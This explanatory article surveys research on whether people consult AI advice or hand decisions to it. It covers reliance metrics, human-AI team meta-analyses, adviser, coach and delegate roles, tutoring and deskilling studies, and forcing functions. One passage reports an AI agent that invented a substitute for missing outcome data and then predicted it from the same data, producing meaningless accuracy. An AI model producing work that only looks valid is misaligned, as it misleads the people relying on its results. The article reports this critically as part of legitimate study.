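# How Interfaces, Organisations and Laws Affect Whether People Consult AI or Let It Decide for Them

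## Consulting an AI and letting it decide

People increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) when making decisions. A doctor looks at a suggested diagnosis before writing her own, and a tenant asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease. They can treat the AI's answer as one input to their own judgement or let it replace that judgement. Which they do depends partly on the person, but also on things other people design, such as the screen they use, how their working day is organised and the rules on who is responsible for the result. Researchers in computer science, psychology and law study these influences, building on decades of work on how people rely on automated machinery.

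For example, a nurse named Ana has a job offer from a clinic in another town. She pastes the offer letter into a chatbot, describes her current job and asks whether to accept. The chatbot recommends accepting, mainly because the pay is better.

Suppose Ana checks the pay figures, notices that the AI's reply left out the night shifts, rings a former colleague who worked at the clinic and then decides. This is *consultation*, because she used the AI's output as one input to her own decision. She may well agree with the AI and accept the job, but it is still consultation because the term describes how she decided. If she instead reads the first line of the reply and signs, that is *substitution*. She has adopted the output with little or no judgement of her own, even though she signed the contract herself. *Delegation* means deliberately giving the AI a decision to make or an action to carry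 out. For example, Ana might connect an AI agent (software that plans and carries out a series of steps for its user) to her email account and instruct it to accept the best offer that arrives before Friday.

The literature does not use these words consistently. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use "AI delegation" to mean what is called substitution above. They define it as using an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited checking, limited comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. Asking for background information does not necessarily count. One of their examples is a person asking a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to evaluate a job offer. They argue that in many such cases the answer replaces the user's reasoning.

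Substitution and delegation also differ in whether the person has seen the AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed the same people in both situations, in trivia tournaments that paired 23 experienced players with AI teammates. On some questions, an AI could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer, unless the players had already muted it. On others, the players gave their own answer, then saw two AI suggestions and chose a final answer. To decide whether to mute the AI, players had to judge how reliable it was in general. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment and 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points.

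In daily life, the boundary between consulting an AI and letting it decide blurs. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them, from booking travel to supporting someone in emotional distress. In their written answers, respondents often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a human kept oversight or the final say. The paper opens with an imagined scene in which a woman approves four things with a tap before she finishes her coffee, including a reply to her landlord and a rebooked flight. She had the final say on all four, but a record of her taps could not show whether she exercised any judgement.

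Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose two kinds of measure for finding the point where consultation turns into substitution. One is whether people adopt an AI's recommendation when it conflicts with their prior view, expert advice or an alternative that the experimenter deliberately presents. The other is a drop in independent deliberation, seen when people search for less information, spend less time on the options, ask for fewer second opinions or are less willing to justify the decision in their own words.

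None of these is decisive alone. If Ana wanted to stay where she was but changed her mind because the chatbot pointed out a pension clause she had missed, she consulted it well, yet she would score as having adopted advice against her prior view. A quick decision is ambiguous too, since someone who has already weighed three similar offers needs less time for the fourth. Ana's account of her reasons would help to separate these cases, though people can also come up with reasons afterwards. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno predict that repeated exposure to confident AI advice will raise adoption and, in some domains, reduce independent search. Stable or growing deliberation would count against this prediction. They concede that most existing studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, so nobody yet knows how common substitution is in decisions that matter.

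### What design can change, and how to judge it

Design affects these choices at three levels. The first is the interface, which determines what Ana sees and in what order. A chatbot can open with a verdict or begin by asking what she wants from a job, and its makers can present it as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. The second is the organisation, which matters if Ana goes to a public employment service where a human adviser uses the AI. How closely he reads the output will depend partly on how many clients he sees in a day and whether he must justify in writing every *override* (a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation). The third is the law, which raises questions such as whether a person took enough part in a decision for it not to count as automated. That question would concern the clinic if software had sorted its applicants. The levels interact, so an on-screen prompt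 for the adviser's reasons will probably achieve little if he has four minutes per client.

There are at least three ways to judge whether one design is better than another. The first is accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out correct. Accuracy is a good measure when the question is whether a scan shows a tumour, but a poor one when the question is whether Ana should take the job, because nobody can look up the right answer. The second is the welfare of the person affected, who may be the person deciding or someone else, such as a patient or benefit claimant. The third is whether people keep their skills and control, for example whether Ana could weigh the next offer without the chatbot and whether she can contest or undo what an AI has started.

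If the AI judged job offers better than Ana does, obeying it would improve her choices and perhaps her income, but would give her no practice at judging offers. Insisting that people consult the AI rather than obey it can also do harm, sometimes to someone else, as when a patient receives the wrong diagnosis because a doctor preferred her own opinion to a better one. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who worry about lost autonomy, accept that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot find or afford a professional. A fair assessment would compare the advice with what those people would have done without it.

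Research covers the three yardsticks unevenly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. It found that the field mostly studies classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and that 20 of the 22 papers used crowd workers or other lay participants. Few measured lost skill or lost agency.

### Measuring reliance

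*Over-reliance* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person follows. *Under-reliance* is the share of its right answers that the person does not follow. A single number cannot measure both, as an invented example shows. An AI gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and is right in 80. Two people each decide every case after seeing its answers.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right (80 cases) | 76 | 80 |
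| Follows the AI when it is wrong (20 cases) | 14 | 10 |
| Agrees with the AI (100 cases) | 90 | 90 |
| Decides correctly (100 cases) | 82 | 90 |
| Over-reliance | 14/20 = 70% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Under-reliance | 4/80 = 5% | 0/80 = 0% |

When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer from the AI is right. Person A and Person B each reject the AI's answer ten times. B is right all ten times and A six times, so B makes 90 correct decisions and A makes 82. Both have an agreement rate of 90%, so that measure cannot show which of them is consulting well. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to agreement rates, which appeared in eight of the 22 papers they reviewed, and to counts of how often people switch to the AI's answer, which were equally common.

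The arithmetic generalises. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *o* for over-reliance and *u* for under-reliance. In a two-way choice the person's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

For Person A that gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. Someone who always follows the AI has *u* = 0 and *o* = 1, and scores exactly *a*, or 80%. So consultation is more accurate than substitution only when (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is larger than *a* × *u*, meaning that the person corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than she rejects its right ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a percentage point of under-reliance lowers accuracy four times as much as a percentage point of over-reliance. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio is nineteen to one. As the AI improves, a person has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake, so even a careful person can do worse than someone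 who accepts every answer. This is a strong argument for handing some decisions over to AI, if accuracy is the measure.

These shares don't measure whether the AI changed anyone's mind. If a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI gave the same wrong answer, her final error counts as over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe an alternative, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, that starts from the person's unaided first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both measures require people to answer before they see the advice, which may itself change how they think.

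Researchers also use different denominators to calculate over-reliance. Gor and colleagues report a rate of 1.7% in their tournaments, which is not comparable with Person A's 70% because it is a share of all the questions the humans first answered correctly, including those the AIs also got right.

For quantities, such as a price or a probability, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

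Suppose Ana thinks a fair salary for the new post is $60,000, the chatbot's figure is $70,000, and she settles on $63,000. Her weight of advice is 3,000/10,000, or 0.3. Zero would mean that she had ignored the advice and 1 that she had adopted it outright. (If the advice equals her first estimate, the measure has no value, because the denominator is zero.)

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that a mean weight of advice of about 0.3 is typical, but notes that a mean can hide a mixture of strategies. If seven people out of ten ignored the advice and three copied it, the mean would be 0.3 although nobody had moved part of the way. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested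 low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Psychologists call the general pattern egocentric advice discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two possible causes, which are that people anchor on their first number and that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. The weight of advice does not measure whether the advice was good, so a high value can reflect a sensible decision or a very bad one.

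The opposite worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It may cause over-reliance, but the two do not always occur together. A radiologist who examines a scan carefully but misses the same tumour as the AI would be counted as over-relying, though she showed no automation bias. One who accepts every AI result without checking does show the bias, but her over-reliance cannot be detected until the AI makes a mistake. Raees and Papangelis connect over-reliance to a belief that the system is superior and to the mental effort of checking. People accept fewer wrong answers when a right answer is worth the effort, as when writing an email to their boss rather than judging the mood of a tweet.

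Yet people do not always favour a machine's advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno survey experiments in which people gave advice more weight because they believed it came from an algorithm, and others in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that teams failed to take up a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities overall, but in 64.5% when one of the two AIs had confirmed the team's own wrong answer.

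### Combinations of people and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

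When humans outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed humans, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to distrust the advice. This is a hypothesis, as the pooled data don't directly measure that ability.

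The earlier arithmetic applies to the hotel reviews because each review is either fake or genuine. For every hundred reviews, participants rejected about four more correct AI answers than incorrect ones. They would have scored higher if they had always copied the AI, and far lower if they had ignored it.

In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about dividing up the work. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The results for people working with AI also average over those who thought hard about the advice and those who accepted it with little thought. The loss in decision tasks (*g* = −0.27) therefore doesn't show how well consultation works when people consider the advice carefully. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the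 average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Most of those experiments used older, predictive AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. Combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, but this comparison is exploratory and does not establish that the division was the cause.

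The new figures warrant some caution because AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A more important limitation for the choice between consulting an AI and letting it decide is that only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The rest can show that people gained from the AI's help, but not whether they would have gained more by leaving the task to it. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill over time.

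A different objection is that the experiments gave people no chance to become good at consulting. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat better combined results, though the paper treats this difference as tentative.

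The trivia tournaments are consistent with this. Over the rounds, the share of AI disagreements in which teams picked the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the humans' first answers and 77.6% for an imaginary player who always knew which of the team's AIs to believe. However, Gor and colleagues had commissioned questions on which humans and AI have different weaknesses. Pairing a doctor with a diagnostic model would help much less if both tended to miss the same tumours.

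## Advising, coaching or acting: the role given to the AI

Anyone who builds an AI product has to decide whether the AI or the person proposes first, and which of them makes the final decision. Three arrangements are common. An *adviser* proposes something and the person decides what to do with it. A *coach* comments after the person has proposed something. A *delegate* acts alone, and the person sees the result.

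Ana, the nurse with the job offer, could use a chatbot in any of these roles to negotiate her salary. An adviser would draft a counter-offer for her to send, change or drop. A coach would read her own draft and perhaps point out that she had asked for too little. A delegate would email the clinic for her. The same model could fill all three roles, so if they led to different salaries, the model's ability would not be the reason.

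In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) match the roles to existing products. Most chatbots are advisers by default, since they produce an answer that the user can accept, edit or discard. OpenAI's Study Mode and Google's Guided Learning are coaches, because they prompt users to reason first and then give feedback. Products such as ChatGPT Agent are delegates, which act without asking for approval at each step. Other tools similar to coaches include interfaces that record a person's first judgement before showing advice and software that reviews clinicians' notes.

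An adviser or a coach makes consultation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since Ana could send the draft unread or ignore the comments.

### One model in three roles

Zhu and colleagues compared the roles by having 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, so both sides of a swap could gain, but nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade. Players with larger gains earned larger cash bonuses.

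Every group played three games in random order, one with an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all three roles. Players could use or ignore it on every turn, and could not tell whether the others were using it. They could read the delegate's reasons but could not veto its moves.

The researchers measured each group's *surplus*, the total value its members gained by trading, as a share of the most they could have gained had they fully known one another's valuations. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier study with the same rules. When the model played all three seats in a simulation, it did somewhat better, reaching 0.595.

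| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose this role again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Proposals made with the AI's help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in group surplus, compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, AI-assisted proposals | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, manual proposals | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Players liked the adviser best, and 21% wanted no AI at all, but only access to the delegate significantly raised group surplus. That result is no longer significant once Zhu and colleagues correct for having tested three roles, which raises the p-value from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimated increase of 0.084 also looks too high, because it exceeds the 0.058 by which the all-AI groups beat the human groups, even though people in the delegate games handed over only about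 half of their proposals and about a quarter of their replies to other players' offers.

### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call the *human filter*. The delegate sent its proposals directly to the other players, but in the adviser and coach games the AI's ideas had to pass through a person, who often weakened or ignored them. People who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of users changed their offer after hearing its comments, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck with their first choice 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

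This account fits the coach better than the adviser. If players had been spoiling the adviser's proposals, the AI-assisted trades in the adviser games should have been clearly worse than those in the delegate games. But they were nearly as good (3.20 against 3.29) and nearly as numerous (158 against 160). The larger difference was in the trades that people proposed by hand, which were worth 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games.

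Zhu and colleagues attribute that gap to a spillover, in which the delegate's bolder proposals improved the offers available to everyone. They report that players in the delegate games who never used the AI for a proposal gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier study without AI (0.218 against 0.179). If they are right, a person who delegates also helps the people she bargains with. But the players who never used the AI had chosen not to, and good bargainers may have been especially likely to make that choice when using it meant giving up control. Zhu and colleagues accept that self-selection probably explains at least part of the 21.6%. The difference is also not quite significant, even before correction (p = 0.054). And players in the adviser games who made all their own proposals showed no such gain, although those games also had plenty of good AI-assisted trades.

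Time pressure may also explain some of the players' apparent stubbornness. They had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than ten of those seconds to reply. In the adviser and coach games, this left players less time to read and revise, whereas the delegate made its move without them.

Many people said they preferred the adviser because they liked keeping control. Zhu and colleagues think this is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that eases when people can modify its output. However, the instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI was better than people at the game, so caution was reasonable. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people could accept an AI's output or act independently when checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about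 images. Their choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI to be. They revised those beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted, and carried them over from one task to the next even though the AI's accuracy differed. People who learn this slowly would struggle to discover in one short game that a delegate deserved their trust.

One possible compromise is a veto window, in which the AI announces its next action and goes ahead unless the person objects in time. Zhu and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. They point out that users who feel obliged to check every action would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

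The game also makes delegation look better than it would in many real decisions. The experimenters had assigned every chip a value, so a computer could calculate the best possible set of trades. Ana has no such figures for her night shifts or for staying on good terms with her future manager, and she may only work out what she wants while drafting the counter-offer. Human players tended to propose small, even swaps, which lost them money in the game but might build trust in a lasting relationship. Because each game ended after nine turns, with AI available throughout, the experiment could not show whether anyone had become a better bargainer.

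### Tutors that give answers and tutors that give hints

Coaching may be the better role for the AI when the goal is learning. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*).

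Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to ask students what they had tried, give hints gradually and never provide the full solution. Teachers also supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

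During practice, students with only books scored 28 out of 100 on average. Students using GPT Base scored about 14 points higher (48%), and those using GPT Tutor scored 36 points higher (127%). In the exam, the students who had practised with only books scored 32. Those who had used GPT Base scored about 5 points lower (17%). Those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the students with books, so its hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable learning beyond what the textbook offered.

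The students misjudged how the tutors affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. A school that relied on student surveys would have seen no problem with either tutor.

The main objection is that the tutors differed in two ways. GPT Tutor gave hints rather than answers, but it also had access to the correct solution, while GPT Base was correct only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers. Perhaps GPT Base harmed learning by teaching students wrong methods.

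Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam problem to the similar practice problem. If wrong methods were to blame, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong through faulty logic. They found no clear sign of this, although there was weak evidence that arithmetic slips carried over. Users of GPT Base also most often just asked for the answer, which suggests copying. Copying is therefore the likelier explanation, but the trial had no group of students whose tutor gave away answers and was always right, which would have settled the question. Such a group matters more now, because current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023.

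The trial also took place in one school, and students sat each exam straight after practice, so the results provide little evidence of what they remembered months later. Other experiments have found that people can learn from AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people working on maths problems, in which those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. This comparison favours the AI more than the Turkish one, where students without AI still had their textbooks.

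Commercial study modes resemble GPT Tutor, but the Turkish result may not hold for them. Teachers had prepared GPT Tutor for each problem, whereas a general chatbot has to work out what the student is solving and where students usually go wrong. A teacher and another member of staff also watched each class to make sure nobody opened other websites, but a student at home who grows tired of hints can ask for the answer in another window. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, similarly credits the benefits to a set of rules that barred the AI from giving answers and directed it towards strategy and reflection, and suggests that these rules may matter more than the model. A convincing trial of a study mode would randomly assign students to it or to the ordinary chatbot, let them use their assigned version as they normally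 would and test them later without either.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults learning at work face a similar choice, often with a deadline. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. They gave a randomly chosen half an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone could search the web, and everyone took a quiz on Trio afterwards without AI.

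Programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it (p = 0.010). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code, probably because the group without AI had more practice at it. That group encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group.

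In return, the AI group finished only slightly faster on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, all 26 completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Writing to the assistant took up time that some people might otherwise have saved, in one case 11 minutes in total.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

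| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
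| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who had the AI write everything used it as a delegate, and they finished first but learned little. Those who asked it only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer and scored far higher. Using the AI as a coach did not always help people learn, however. People who wrote code and repeatedly sent it to the AI for correction had the lowest scores of all, perhaps because they let the AI work out what was wrong. The two highest scorers had the AI write the code first, then asked it questions until they understood.

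These patterns can suggest hypotheses but are weak evidence about cause. The trial randomly assigned who had the assistant, not how they used it, and curious or able programmers may ask more questions. With two to seven people in each group, one unusual person could shift an average a lot. The trial's main result is more reliable, though it covers a single hour with one library. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it later. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents, which require even less of the user, would harm learning more.

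Later research also suggests that the way people use AI matters. In an experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Because people chose whether to ask, the second finding doesn't establish that asking made them worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Most users' skills grew more slowly when their practice records showed stronger signs of AI use, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. Strong programmers may use AI to practise better. Or users who let AI replace their practice may never reach the rosters,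 because elite competitions forbid AI and admit only people who have kept learning.

### Skill loss among experienced doctors

The school and programming trials tested whether people acquire a skill, but experts who use AI might also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence for this is an observational study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

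Four Polish centres introduced AI for detecting polyps during colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The AI acted as an adviser, since doctors still carried out the examinations. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, according to The Hospitalist. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 procedures, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), according to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the six-point drop.

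After the AI arrived, the centres decided at random which examinations would use it, but the test for skill loss was not randomised. It compared the periods before and after the AI's introduction, with no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI. The patients may also have changed between the two periods. Detection was much more likely in men and in people over 60, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, they could not adjust for everything that might have differed. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI's introduction.

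Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have grown used to its help and paid less attention when it was off, in which case "deskilling" is the wrong word. Three months is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 procedures to forget how to recognise a growth. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI. Retraining would address lost skill, but lost attention might call for changes to how doctors alternate between examinations with and without AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the finding needs confirmation and that no established remedy exists.

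### Today's result or later ability

Whether these losses should put anyone off depends on how often the person will have to work without the AI. The colonoscopy figures allow a rough calculation, if we assume that the six-point drop is real and that the AI caused it. Let *s* be the share of examinations that use AI and *d* the number of percentage points by which detection with AI exceeds the old unaided rate. The overall change in detection is then

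*s* × *d* − (1 − *s*) × 6.

For patients as a whole to benefit, the AI has to add more than six points if the clinic uses it for half its examinations, and more than about 0.7 points if the clinic uses it for 90%. A clinic with reliable AI in every room could therefore find more adenomas even after a large loss of unaided skill, while one that uses AI only on some days could find fewer than before it bought the software.

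The same reasoning explains why the delegate can be best in the bargaining game and a poor choice in a classroom. Bargainers want the surplus, which is worth the same whoever produces it. A practice problem is set only so that the student learns by solving it, and an AI that solves it defeats that purpose. In much of working life, both the result and the learning matter. An employer needs the code by Friday and also needs somebody next year who can tell whether code is any good. A person loses little skill by delegating a one-off task, such as translating a form for a holiday visa. But a coach is probably worth the extra time for a trainee's first fifty contracts, even if a delegate would produce better ones.

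An organisation can easily miss this effect on learning because its usual records show how much work people finish rather than how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data from real workplaces cover huge numbers of people but reveal little about their learning, while controlled studies measure learning on a small scale, so it doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning across society. A firm could fill some of this gap by occasionally giving staff a task to do without AI, much as the Turkish school did with its exams.

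Skill can also affect today's result, because someone has to notice when a delegate makes a mistake. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour and an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions noted. Without guidance, the agent made up a substitute for the missing information and then predicted it from the same data it had used to create it, so the model's accuracy was high but meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this error. People who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work, while those with more expertise in data science tended to break the problem down, question the agent's assumptions and finish less. The study was small and did not assign anyone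 to delegate, so the effects of expertise and working style are hard to separate. But it suggests that the bargaining result depends on having a delegate that is reliably good at the task. If the delegate is unreliable, the people who benefit most from its help may also be the least able to spot its errors.

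## Making people think before they see the AI's answer

People might be more likely to notice an AI's mistakes if they think about the problem before they see its answer. If Ana starts by reading that she should accept the job, she may spend the next few minutes finding reasons to agree. If she has already written down that the night shifts put her off, she will probably notice that the AI's reply doesn't mention them.

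Seeing the AI's answer first may cause *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one meets. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 people to rate four products. Everyone read the product description, then saw the AI summary and some customer reviews in either order, and gave new ratings after each step. The summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, but often underestimated how far the summaries had swayed them. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show which order leads to better purchases. But people can't easily correct for an influence they haven't noticed, which is a reason to change the order on the page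 rather than just warn the reader.

### Three ways to delay the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in an interface that makes a person think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. Even before AI, the evidence that it worked there was mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training in how thinking goes wrong, but also a study in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

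Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice in three ways. In one design, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, which gave them time to form a guess to compare with it. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button, on the theory that people pay more attention to advice they have asked for and may resist advice they haven't.

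These designs were a response to the failure of AI explanations to prevent over-reliance. Many researchers had hoped that if an AI explained its suggestions, people would spot the bad ones. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, though only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

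### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants looked at a list of about ten ingredients and chose which one to remove to cut the most carbohydrate. They then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. It was right 75% of the time, and when it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

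Each participant tried two designs, chosen at random, and answered 12 scored questions with each. In one design, people worked without AI. In other designs, they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One version of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining designs gave the same suggestion and explanation through one of the three forcing functions. These are the results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

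| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on questions where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. On the full task, which also required people to choose the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference.

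Forcing did not significantly change total accuracy, which was one percentage point higher for the first choice and two points lower for the full task (33% with forcing, 35% without). Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 75%.

### Does friction make people reject good advice?

If people caught more of the AI's errors but their total score stayed the same, they must have answered fewer questions correctly when the AI was right. We can estimate from the averages in the table that, on those questions, people with plain explanations chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time and people with forcing functions about 67%. Under-reliance rose from roughly 28% to 33%. For every hundred questions, people with forcing functions gave nearly five more correct answers where the AI was wrong and nearly four fewer where it was right.

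This estimate comes from rounded averages, and some of the five-point loss may be chance. But it suggests that the value of friction depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. If forcing had the same two effects with other AIs, it would raise people's accuracy when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time and lower it above that. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would give nearly four fewer correct answers per hundred. They might behave differently with a better AI, perhaps rejecting less of its good advice, so the exact threshold is unreliable. Still, a designer who wants accuracy should find out how often the AI is wrong before adding a delay.

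### Who likes it and who benefits

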